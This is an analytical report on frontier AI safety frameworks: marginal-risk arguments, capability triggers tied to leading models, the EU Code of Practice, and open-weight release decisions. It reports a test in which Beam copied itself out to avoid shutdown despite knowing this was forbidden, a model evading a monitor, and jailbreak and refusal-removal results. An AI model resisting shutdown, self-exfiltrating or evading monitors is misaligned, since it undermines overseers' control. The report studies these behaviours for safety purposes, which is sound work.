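Attackers can use an unguarded model only if they know about it. They may not, because developers do not always publish what their models can do, and a would-be attacker may have heard of only the most famous assistants. Meta, for example, did not name the three open-weight models it tested on weapons tasks, so readers of its report learn that such a model exists but not which one.

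Switching must also be easy. It usually is between two chatbots, but not from a chatbot to a large open-weight model, which takes hardware and some skill to run.

Finally, using two unguarded models together must be no more dangerous than using one. Williams and colleagues think this is the least likely of the three to hold, because models have different strengths. In August 2026, for example, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was unusually good at finding software flaws but weaker at some other security tasks. An attacker might use it to find a way in and a different model to carry out the rest of the attack. A second unguarded model could then push the risk above 2%, even if every attacker already knew about the first.

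To apply the first two conditions to the five-developer example, suppose 30% of attackers would not find or switch to the unguarded model. With one model unguarded, the yearly risk is 0.2 + 0.7 × 1.8 = 1.46%. If a second developer drops its safeguards and its model reaches the remaining 30%, the risk rises to 2%. The second developer's marginal risk is 0.54 percentage points, more than twice the 0.2% total risk when all five models were guarded.

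That figure applies to a follower with a very popular product. If the second model also missed 30% of the remaining attackers, it would add about 0.38 points, and a third model with the same reach would add about 0.11. A follower's choice therefore matters most when there is only one unguarded model, and the sceptic's argument becomes more accurate as the number grows.

Nobody has measured the 30%, and the true figure probably varies a lot by type of attacker. A professional criminal group will compare models and pick the best, while an angry amateur may try whichever one they already have open. Many biological thresholds concern amateurs, so perfect switching is a particularly poor assumption for those thresholds.

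A company must also establish that its rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards, and Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. For example, Meta could see that GPT-5.4 answered most of its pathogen questions, but not whether OpenAI would ban people who asked too many. The comparison is easier with open-weight models, which anyone can test. Competitive pressure gives a company a reason to resolve any doubt in favour of the conclusion that would justify weaker safeguards.

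### Accidents and loss of control

The risks discussed so far come from people who choose which model to misuse. When harm comes from a model's own behaviour, one developer's unsafe model does not substitute for another's, so the risks add up.

Suppose an assistant gives dangerously wrong medical advice to one user in a million. A company with 100 million users would harm about 100 people. If a second company with 100 million different users copied its weak safeguards, it would harm about 100 more, and the harm at the first company would not reduce that number. Williams and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chatbots that encourage suicide or worsen a user's delusions.

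The risks of losing control of independent models roughly add up as long as each model's risk is small. If each model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99% with two models and 4.9% with five. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might make each other more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code. *marginal risk is bs* compares AI companies to laboratories that work on dangerous viruses. A laboratory with a 1% monthly chance of starting a pandemic is not excused because another is equally careless. The comparison is persuasive for accidents, because two careless laboratories create nearly twice the risk of one, but less so for misuse, where an attacker may need only one model.

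The risks stop adding up in this way when each is very large. A commenter on the post imagined developers who each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. In that scenario, the first to succeed determines what happens, and its AI has only a 10% chance of being safe.

| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
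|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds less than three percentage points to a risk of almost 90%. The post's author had first assumed that each developer's share would be roughly the total divided by the number of developers, but accepted the correction. The example is hardly reassuring, though, since the third developer's marginal risk is low only because the other two have already made a catastrophe very likely.

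The author adds that developers use similar methods, so if one model escapes control, others may be prone to escape too. An extra developer then adds less risk than the calculation that assumes independent risks would suggest. The author also notes that more developers mean more competition, which could lead all of them to take bigger risks.

The risk of losing control of an AI is zero in a world without AI, so the marginal risk over that baseline is the total risk from AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* therefore treats loss of control, unlike misuse, as having no ordinary baseline. A follower might reasonably claim that its model is too weak to escape control, but not that the risk is acceptable because a leader is already running a model just as likely to escape.

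### The case for counting rivals' models

Safeguards cost money, slow down releases and annoy users by blocking some harmless questions. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, they may do very little to reduce risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts this argument for open-weight models, saying that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates cheap, accessible capabilities. Strict safeguards could even do some harm if they drive ordinary users to a competitor whose model is worse in other ways.

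Safeguards are worthwhile only if they prevent enough damage to justify their cost. Suppose a successful attack would cost $10 billion, and safeguards cost each of the five developers $30 million a year. If all five adopt them, they spend $150 million and prevent an expected $180 million of damage, so the safeguards are worthwhile. If four refuse and attackers switch freely to their models, the fifth spends $30 million and prevents no damage.

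The answer changes again if some attackers would not switch to an unguarded rival. If there is one such rival and 30% of attackers would not use it, a follower's safeguards prevent up to $54 million of expected damage, which is more than they cost. If there are two, and 30% of attackers would independently not use each one, only 9% are left without an unguarded model. The follower's safeguards then prevent at most about $16 million of expected damage, which is less than they cost. In that case, the follower has a fair case for spending the money on something else, such as helping hospitals defend their networks or paying for better screening of DNA orders.

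These calculations leave out a lot. Ziosi and colleagues caution that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high and many of the harms are hard to price. Williams and colleagues note that safeguards also benefit the company by earning the trust of customers and staff, giving it a head start on future regulation and partly protecting its reputation after an incident. They still find the basic intuition reasonable, and it is, because a company with a limited safety budget should care whether a measure prevents any harm.

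A company has good reason to consider rivals' models when choosing safeguards, because those models affect how much each safeguard would achieve. But this is a poor reason to include them in the baseline for deciding whether its own model is dangerous. The company can keep the two decisions separate by comparing its model with a world without general-purpose AI to see whether it has crossed a threshold, and then considering rivals' models when it chooses safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 framework had roughly this structure. It used a 2023 baseline to judge the model, and a separate competitor clause let the company reconsider its safeguards in response to a rival.

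Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk from all models by the time it becomes unacceptable. A follower could also publish its results against both baselines. In the novice bioweapon example, it would report an increase of five points over a world without AI and zero over rival models. Readers would then know that the model was dangerous and that rival models were too.

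## Triggers tied to what leading models have already shown

A follower can use test results from leading models as evidence about its own. If OpenAI has tested a model and judged it dangerous in biology, and a follower's new model does about as well on similar tests, the follower has good reason to suspect that its model is dangerous too, even before it runs any difficult experiments. A trigger tied to the frontier turns this comparison into a rule, but there are two such rules and they have opposite effects.

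Under a duty-adding rule, if another developer has judged a model dangerous and a follower's model scores about as well, the follower must presume that its own model is dangerous and apply equal safeguards unless it can show otherwise. Under a duty-removing rule, the follower may do less, or nothing, if a similar model is already available or if its own model does not pass the frontier. Matching GPT-5.4 in biology is therefore a reason to apply safeguards under the first rule and to skip them under the second.

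Rules that remove a duty rest on one of two arguments. The safety argument is that the follower's model is weaker than one that testers found to be safe. The availability argument is that the follower's model is no stronger than one people can already use. In the table, *D* is a model's level of dangerous capability, *T* is the threshold, *s* is a test score and *m* is a margin for error. *R* is the reference model, which belongs to the other developer, and *F* is the follower's model.

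| Rule | What the follower knows | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Duty-adding | *D*(*R*) ≥ *T* and *s*(*F*) ≥ *s*(*R*) − *m* | Presume *D*(*F*) ≥ *T* |
| Duty-removing, safety argument | *D*(*R*) < *T* and *s*(*F*) < *s*(*R*) | Presume *D*(*F*) < *T* |
| Duty-removing, availability argument | *R* is available and *s*(*F*) ≤ *s*(*R*) | No duty, whatever *D*(*F*) is |

The duty-adding rule and the safety argument are both reasonable when test scores correctly rank models by how dangerous they are, as both assume. The availability argument does not establish whether the follower's model is dangerous. It is the marginal-risk argument with rivals' current models as the baseline, and it allows the same gradual rise in total risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) makes this criticism of existing frameworks.

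### Precedents in existing frameworks

The framework of G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, exempts models that are probably harmless from in-depth testing. According to the text that METR reproduces, G42 first runs preliminary tests. It presumes that its model is below a threshold if the model does worse on relevant open-source benchmarks than an outside model "evaluated to be definitively below the capability threshold". G42 must test in depth only if the preliminary tests cannot rule out a dangerous capability.

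This is a sensible way for a smaller developer to save money, but it will probably become less useful. Claude Sonnet 4 probably would not meet the "definitively" standard, because Anthropic left it at its lower safety level on mixed evidence. As more leading models are rated dangerous, G42 will have to compare its models with older and weaker ones, which G42's models will often outscore. Language could also distort the comparison, because a model built for Arabic or Hindi might do badly on an English test and still give dangerous advice in its main language. Under its framework, G42 may test such models in those languages.

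Magic, an American company that builds coding models, has a fixed trigger for starting dangerous-capability tests. Once a newly trained model exceeds 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Magic must add a full set of these tests and planned safeguards to its policy before it develops the model much further or releases it. If the tests are not ready, it must halt development. In a separate clause, Magic promises to run tests before it releases a model that exceeds "the current frontier of coding performance". On its own, that clause would require nothing of a developer behind the frontier. The 50% trigger mostly fixes this, though a model could still be good at biology while scoring 50% or less on LiveCodeBench.

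Meta's framework requires a comparison with other models but attaches no rating to the result. Early in a project, Meta estimates a model's capabilities, uses and computing needs. It then identifies a "reference class" of comparable models, including other companies', which helps it anticipate risks and choose tests and safeguards. During development, Meta checks its model against what it expects of the class and uses the results as one trigger for further tests. This is a weak duty-adding rule, because a rival's results can lead Meta to test more but do not require it to presume its model is dangerous.

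Anthropic's 2025 policy likewise called for the final assessment to include any available outside evaluations of "similar models", according to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* makes the availability argument and proposes matching safeguards to how a release compares with the best closed models. It would reserve the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open-weight models that exceed them. A follower's model would almost never meet that condition, however dangerous it was. The paper acknowledges that a comparison at release cannot determine how much harm a model might do later, because users can retrain it.

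Similarly, under its framework, Google DeepMind can accept security for a model's weights if it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities. If the rest of the industry is careless, this could allow Google DeepMind to use weaker security than it recommends.

### The European clause on similar models

The most detailed precedent is in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, relaxes some duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model. A developer need not hire independent evaluators for such a model or publish a summary of its safety report. This duty-removing rule uses a much stricter version of the safety argument than G42's.

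The reference must be a "safe reference model", which meets three conditions. It must have been on the market before the chapter came out, or have gone through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must know enough about its design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. There must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

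The new model must then score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on light tests of both general and dangerous capabilities. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm, or know of any difference in safeguards or behaviour that would materially increase the risk. If the developer is unsure about any of this, it must leave a wider safety margin.

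A rival's model can serve as the reference, but usually only in theory. The code assumes that a developer knows enough about its own models, and about any other model if it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. Meta could not get that information for GPT-5.4. It could get the weights of a rival's open-weight model, but perhaps not the rest. The clause therefore mainly helps a company that releases a series of similar models.

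The first condition is weak because a model that was on sale before the chapter came out can satisfy it without any assessment. Only the requirement that there be no other grounds for concern would then stop a developer from choosing an old model with poor safeguards. If the reference model turns out to be unsafe, the code gives the developer six months to find a new one or complete the skipped work. That is a long time to leave a model on the market with reduced checks, since followers are often only four to eight months behind the frontier.

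### A duty-adding rule, step by step

None of these companies presumes that its model is dangerous because a rival has rated a similar one dangerous. OpenAI does something close to this with its own models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* explains that it treated GPT-5's reasoning model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, as it had treated an earlier product, ChatGPT agent. The company's Instant models took on the same duties later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* describes the first of them to be treated as "High" in both biology and cyber. A duty-adding rule would extend this practice from one company's models to the whole industry:

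1. For each type of risk, the follower lists the models that another developer or a government institute has tested and judged dangerous. The weakest of them is the reference.
2. The follower runs tests for which it has the reference's scores. It uses a version of its own model that does not refuse, with the same tools and number of attempts.
3. If its model comes within the margin *m* of the reference on any of the main tests, it presumes the same rating.
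4. Before release, it applies safeguards that work at least as well as the leader's, or as well as its own framework requires, whichever is stricter.
5. It can overturn the presumption with harder tests, provided it publishes the results.
6. If it has no suitable reference or its model scores well below one, its own fixed threshold still applies.

The rule uses the weakest dangerous model for comparison because a follower's model may be past the threshold and still far behind the best model. A match on any main test is enough to trigger the rule because a false alarm at this stage only leads to more testing, while a miss could lead to a release without safeguards.

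A model presumed dangerous only by comparison should not itself become a reference, because small margins would add up. Suppose the margin is five points and a model that scored 60 really was dangerous. One follower would presume its model dangerous at 55, a second would do the same at 50, and a fourth would be applying safeguards at 40, although nobody had shown that any model below 60 was dangerous.

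The margin has to allow for differences in how companies run their tests, which can change scores substantially. On CyBench, the set of hacking challenges, Meta reports that Muse Spark solved 65.4% with one attempt at each challenge, 79.0% with ten and 82.2% with thirty. Allowing only one submitted answer per attempt lowered the single-attempt score by 5.6 points. If two companies used different settings, a ten-point gap between their published scores might not reflect any difference in capability.

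### Trying the rule on Muse Spark

GPT-5.4 is a useful reference for Muse Spark because Meta ran both models on many of the same tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) came out on 5 March, about five weeks before Meta launched Muse Spark. The table applies the rule to each type of risk. Meta's loss-of-control category covers both AI research and hiding from monitors.

| Type of risk | Muse Spark compared with GPT-5.4 | OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.4 | Result of the rule | Meta's rating before safeguards |
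|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Higher on 7 of 10 tests | High | Presumed high | High |
| Cyber | About level on knowledge; far behind on complete attacks | High | Presumed high, then overturned | Moderate or lower |
| AI research | Lower on both tests | Below High | No presumption | Moderate or lower |
| Hiding from monitors | Higher on both tests | None | No presumption | Moderate or lower |

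Muse Spark did worse on three biology tests, one of them by only 0.3 points. OpenAI had kept the "High" rating from its previous models, and its new evidence was mixed. GPT-5.4 beat the median expert on a virology test but fell short of the expert baseline on written questions about faulty laboratory procedures. OpenAI's rating was therefore cautious, and Meta would have taken on that caution by adopting it.

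Meta reached the same rating through much more work, including the 44 tasks it wrote with Faculty. But Meta also learned from that work which parts of a weapons project its model could help with, something it could not have learned by comparing scores.

Step 4 matters here because GPT-5.4 fell short of Meta's minimum for refusing dangerous biology requests. A rule that required developers only to match the leader's safeguards would have lowered Meta's standard.

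In cyber, the result depends on which tests count. On WMDP-Cyber, a multiple-choice test of hacking knowledge, Muse Spark scored 89.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 90.1%, so Meta would have had to presume that its model was dangerous. Meta could then have pointed to harder tests such as CyScenarioBench, which requires complete attacks across several machines. GPT-5.4 solved 5 of 11 scenarios on that test at least once, and Muse Spark solved none of 10.

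The same security company, Irregular, ran this test on both models, which makes the comparison more reliable than one between two developers' own figures. Muse Spark's failure to complete any attack is good evidence that it falls below Meta's threshold, because the threshold describes something close to a complete attack. Scoring below GPT-5.4 would not have been enough, since a model can be weaker than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. To overturn the presumption, a follower has to compare its model with the threshold itself.

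OpenAI was also unsure about its own cyber rating. It wrote that it could not be certain GPT-5.4 had the dangerous capabilities, but could not rule them out because the model had met all its warning marks. One of those marks was based on an internal set of simulated networks, on which GPT-5.4 passed 11 of 15 scenarios. Meta could not run that test, so it could compare the models only on tests that OpenAI had not used for the rating.

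The rule is less useful for loss of control. OpenAI rates its models on AI self-improvement, and it concluded that GPT-5.4 could not match a capable mid-career research engineer. Muse Spark scored lower than GPT-5.4 on both AI research tests that the two models took, so the rule would have given Meta no reason to presume that Muse Spark was dangerous.

But Muse Spark completed a hidden task without alerting a monitor in 8.8% of attempts, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4. It also scored 39.8% on a set of stealth tests from Google DeepMind, compared with GPT-5.4's 14.3%. OpenAI lists the ability to undermine safeguards as a subject for research and gives it no rating, so Meta had to rely on its own tests here, regardless of what it had promised about OpenAI's ratings.

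The rule matches Meta's ratings in every category, but this is only modest evidence that it works, because both rely on many of the same test results.

### Muse Spark 1.1 three months later

Meta's next model is a harder test of the rule. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026), Meta could no longer rule out a "high" cyber risk. The model solved 92.9% of the CyBench challenges at the first attempt, enough to trigger Meta's more difficult tests.

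On those tests, Muse Spark 1.1 was still far behind GPT-5.4. It completed one of the ten CyScenarioBench scenarios, once in 20 attempts. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, it solved 5 of 869 tasks. In the results published with the test, GPT-5.4 solved 61, though with different software tools.

Meta rated its model "high" as a precaution, partly because the model had improved and partly because outside developers could now connect it to their own tools. Under Meta's fixed threshold, that rating led to safeguards. If Meta had looked only at how far its model trailed GPT-5.4, the leader, it could have argued that the model was safe and might not have added them.

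### What a follower gains

A rule that adds duties gives a follower time to prepare. Its notice is roughly its lag behind the leader minus the time the leader takes to publish a rating. If a follower is five months behind and the leader publishes a month after release, the follower has four months to build filters and hire testers. Muse Spark's developer could have had longer, since OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" in biology in August 2025, eight months before Muse Spark's launch. A follower only a few weeks behind gets little or no notice.

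Followers can also reuse the leader's account of how harm would happen. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced ways to exploit software, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. A follower can test for these skills without repeating the study.

A company that accepts the presumption can also skip the most expensive experiments and spend the money on safeguards. The European Commission suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA, which have no capability thresholds, could adopt a leader's ratings instead of writing their own thresholds.

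The rule's greatest benefit may be that it shifts the burden of proof to the developer. xAI placed Grok 4.6 below its unpublished biology thresholds, although the model scored 67.4% on a virology test and Meta measured GPT-5.4 at 49.5% on the same test. The companies may have run the test differently, but the gap is large enough to justify a presumption that Grok 4.6 is dangerous. Under a duty-adding rule, xAI would have had to apply the safeguards for a dangerous model or publish evidence that Grok 4.6 was not one. A company's claim in a launch announcement that it has matched the leaders could also justify such a presumption.

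### Where the comparison fails

Test scores can mislead in either direction. Muse Spark did about as well as GPT-5.4 on a test of hacking knowledge but was much worse at hacking, so a rule that relied on the knowledge test alone would have required unnecessary safeguards. A follower that wanted to avoid the rule could choose tests on which its model was weak. Leaders or government institutes could make this harder by naming the tests that matter for each threshold.

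The leading models with the strongest safeguards are the hardest to use as references, as Meta found when Claude Opus 4.6 refused too many biology questions. A developer behind the frontier needs either the leading developer to publish scores for a version of its model that does not refuse, or an outside tester with access to both companies' models.

A leading developer's rating can be wrong. If OpenAI rates a harmless model "High", every follower that relies on the rating adopts safeguards it does not need, at least until it can overturn the presumption. If OpenAI misses a dangerous capability, followers get no warning from a rule that adds duties based on OpenAI's rating, but their own thresholds still apply. The same mistake does more damage under a rule like G42's, because a follower could skip the in-depth tests that might have revealed the capability.

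Ratings from different companies may not mean the same thing either, as their differing cyber thresholds show. OpenAI and Meta are closer in biology, where OpenAI's "High" level covers helping people with basic technical training create known threats, much like one of Meta's threat scenarios. A follower should therefore check whether the leader's rating concerns the same attacker, target and amount of help as its own.

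Triggers tied to leading models' capabilities can still work when a leader restricts access to a model, as long as its test results are public. Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, but its CyberGym score of 83.1% is public, and ExploitGym reports that it solved 157 tasks. Other developers could compare their models with these figures. If a leader keeps a model's existence or test results secret, other developers get no notice.

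A follower may also be the first to reach a capability. When Z.ai's GLM-5.3 outscored GPT-5.6 Sol at finding software flaws, a rule that adds duties based on what leading models have shown would have given it at least the "High" cyber rating that OpenAI had given Sol. But developers could not have used that rule to tell whether GLM-5.3 had crossed a higher threshold that no earlier model had reached.

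Finally, a leader's safeguards may not work in a follower's product. Meta designed its first Muse Spark safeguards for a chat assistant. When it opened Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers, attackers could also hide jailbreaks in the instructions that developers give the model. In Meta's tests of cyber misuse, such jailbreaks succeeded 2.8% of the time against Meta's finished system and 39.1% against GPT-5.5. The comparison favours Meta, which developed the jailbreaks on early versions of its own model and could train against similar ones. But it still shows why a follower must test safeguards in its own product instead of relying on copying a leader.

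### Fixed, tied and combined triggers

A combined trigger requires safeguards if either the follower's own threshold or the duty-adding rule requires them. The table shows what each trigger would have required in the cases above, and adds a case in which a leader crosses a threshold before anyone else. The last column shows a duty-removing rule that imposes no requirements on a model unless it passes the public frontier.

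| Case | Fixed trigger | Duty-adding rule | Combined trigger | Duty-removing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, biology | Safeguards | Safeguards, with more notice | Safeguards, with more notice | Nothing |
| Muse Spark, cyber | Nothing | Nothing, after harder tests | Nothing, after harder tests | Nothing |
| Muse Spark 1.1, cyber | Safeguards | Unclear | Safeguards | Nothing |
| Grok 4.6, biology | Nothing, by xAI's own account | Safeguards or published evidence | Safeguards or published evidence | Nothing, unless it led in biology |
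| GLM-5.3, finding software flaws | Nothing, because Z.ai had no published threshold | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| A leader's first crossing | Safeguards | Nothing | Safeguards | Safeguards |

The fixed trigger works well for companies with clear thresholds and good tests but does little for companies whose thresholds are missing or secret. The duty-adding rule helps with those companies but has no effect on a leader that reaches a capability first. The combined trigger covers both situations. The duty-removing rule is the worst for followers, because it would have let Meta release Muse Spark without biological safeguards simply because GPT-5.4 was already available.

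The combined trigger's main drawback is more false alarms. Suppose a follower's own tests miss 20% of dangerous models, the comparison misses 30%, and the errors are independent. Together they would miss only 6%. But if the tests also wrongly flag 10% of safe models and the comparison flags 15%, a company using both would flag 23.5% of its safe models. The real improvement in detection would probably be smaller than in this invented example, because a model that testers prompt badly will look weak by both methods.

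A company could reduce the cost by borrowing G42's idea for models at the lower end. Suppose testers have found one model safe at a score of 40 and another dangerous at 60, and the margin is five points. The company could run only light tests on models that scored below 35, presume that models at 55 or above were dangerous, and test those in between in depth. It would then spend most of its testing budget on the models it was least sure about.

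This only works if the follower cannot choose the most lenient rating. A follower that accepted xAI's judgement of Grok 4.6 could use Grok 4.6 as its safe model and skip in-depth tests on a model that scored 60% in virology. That score is well above those of Muse Spark and GPT-5.4, which their developers had treated as dangerous. When ratings conflict, the follower should use the stricter one until someone shows it is wrong.

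## Open-weight followers and the safety floor

The safety floor for a dangerous capability is the weakest protection a misuser must overcome among all the accessible models that have it. If *Dᵢ* is model *i*'s level of the capability, *T* is the threshold and *pᵢ* is the effort needed to get dangerous help from the model, then:

safety floor = the smallest *pᵢ* among accessible models with *Dᵢ* ≥ *T*

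The effort needed to misuse a model includes getting past refusals and filters and overcoming practical obstacles, such as finding the hardware to run a large one. A determined misuser will look for the capable model that is easiest to misuse, so one poorly protected model sets the safety floor, however carefully other developers guard theirs.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) shows how much one model can matter. It tested 52 models on 398 dangerous biology requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of them and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. Someone with access only to DeepSeek-V3.1 would have got answers to 379 of the requests. Adding five more models would have raised this to 388, and the other 46 would have added nothing.

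The test recorded whether a model answered, not whether the answer was correct. DeepSeek-V3.1 is an old model, and someone who needed expert guidance through a long project would have to find a stronger one. Each level of capability therefore has its own safety floor. Only the leaders' models reach the highest level, and the floor there can drop suddenly when an open-weight follower catches up.

The floor is the wrong measure for accidents and loss of control, because each deployment is another chance for them to happen and so adds to the total risk. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company tested Beam, its first open-weight model, before release by giving it chances to escape human control in 16 simulated scenarios. In one, Beam learned that it would be shut down before it could finish a job and began copying itself to an outside workspace, usually after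 acknowledging in its reasoning that this was not allowed.

### A decision that comes before release

Most safeguards that a threshold calls for stop working once anyone can download the weights. UK AISI points out that filters, monitoring and bans all depend on controlling access to the model. Users can also train away the model's refusals, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

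Developers of closed models can strengthen safeguards for every user at once after release, which open-weight developers cannot do. Marshall and colleagues retested four closed models within weeks and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, apparently because Google had added a filter outside the model. Closed models' safeguards can also weaken after release. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell by 15 percentage points and Grok 4.20's by 12.

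Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. This protection should last longer than training a model to refuse, because someone who wanted to misuse the model would have to teach it the missing knowledge. Thinking Machines, which develops the open-weight Inkling models, cites early research in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* in which filtering made models worse at harmful tasks without affecting their other abilities. But filtering is not yet reliable. CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that models trained on DNA and protein sequences may retain knowledge that developers tried to filter out, and that common techniques can recover it.

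The important decision for an open-weight developer is whether to publish the weights. That decision should depend on whether the model would cross the threshold after a capable misuser retrained it. The developer should also leave a wider margin for error than it would for a closed model, because it cannot correct a mistake after publication.

A developer can learn more before releasing a model's weights by widening access in stages. Thinking Machines suggests starting with a small group of users, then opening monitored access to the public, and releasing the weights only if the evidence supports it. Before release, customers can fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, where the developer can still watch for misuse and withdraw access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety. Deciding what evidence should move a model from one stage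 to the next is hard, and Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not settled this.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or cyber, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

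In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build a similar model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

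They then trained it further in two domains. In biology, they used specialist data and taught the model to search the web more effectively. They compared the result with a non-refusing version of OpenAI's closed model o3 and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
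| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about the stages of a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four more tests. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

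In cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges, but this barely helped. Every version scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. gpt-oss often failed through ordinary mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts in private, but would probably be noticed on a live network.

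OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" capability even after this training. OpenAI also found that on most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might slightly increase the biological capability already available, and they say their results contributed to the decision to release.

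The study is a good model for other developers because it tested what an attacker could turn gpt-oss into. Its comparison with other open-weight models was also cautious because the researchers did not fine-tune them, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was.

The finding that gpt-oss was below "High" is less certain. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for the real tasks, and attackers may later find better tools and methods than OpenAI used. The model may also have been only just below the threshold, since OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology only a month earlier. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that OpenAI made the decision under its own framework, without outside oversight, and that the approach relies on a changing standard.

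### When every developer repeats the argument

OpenAI's two questions are whether a model can reach "High" capability and whether it advances the open-weight frontier. Only the answer to the second depends on what rivals have released, and each new release makes it easier for the next developer to answer no. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open-weight releases could push the frontier to high or critical levels without any single release making a clear difference, and they advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

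Later developers have relied more on comparisons with rivals. When Thinking Machines released Inkling in 2026, it mainly asked whether the weights would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It tested versions trained to comply with harmful requests and found them comparable to those models. It also considered whether Inkling would make existing capabilities easier to use, which is sensible because greater ease of use can lower the safety floor even when a model adds no new capabilities.

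Reflection went further in November 2026 by building the comparison into its ratings. It rated Beam "Limited" for all four of its severe risks, which means that a model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, or materially expand the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models". In biology, Reflection compared Beam with twelve such models, including gpt-oss-120b and Inkling, whose own developers had justified releasing them partly by comparison with earlier models.

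A rating like this can stay the same while models become much more capable. Beam scored 52% on the text questions of a virology test on which human experts averaged 21.1%. Meta's Muse Spark scored 49.7% on a version of the same test, and Meta rated its biology risk as high. The versions may differ, and Meta relied mainly on harder tasks, but the ratings probably differ mainly because the companies used different baselines. Meta's baseline was what people could do without general-purpose AI, and Reflection's was what they could do with other open-weight models.

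Reflection also ran a trial with people, and the results show how little such a comparison can establish. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Seventeen scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi user earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points.

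Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The many zeros are some evidence for this, but the trial had no group without AI and was far too small to rule out danger from unusually successful users. If one of ten participants does well, the true proportion of users who would do well could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. Reflection treats the trial as only one piece of evidence.

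Another weakness of the argument is that the least careful developers set the baseline. According to UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of building software attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the most cyber-capable open-weight model. It also got further than GLM-5.2 through a simulated network attack. By OpenAI's 2025 reasoning, a jump like this called for a close look at absolute risk. The two bodies published their findings on 23 July, and TechInformed later reported that Moonshot had released Kimi K3's weights. Any developer that now compares its model with "existing open-weight models" is using a standard that Moonshot helped to set.

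### Safeguards on open-weight models in 2026

Reflection's tests let readers compare capability and refusals across open-weight models. The table includes the models that scored above 50% in virology and two others that refused many dangerous requests.

| Open-weight model | Virology questions answered correctly (%) | Dangerous biology requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 56.4 | 35.9 or lower |
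| Inkling | 55.5 | 35.9 or lower |
| Beam | 52.0 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.0 | 35.9 or lower |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5 | 35.9 or lower |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.5 | 35.9 or lower |
| Muse Glimmer | – | 77.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | – | 61.3 |

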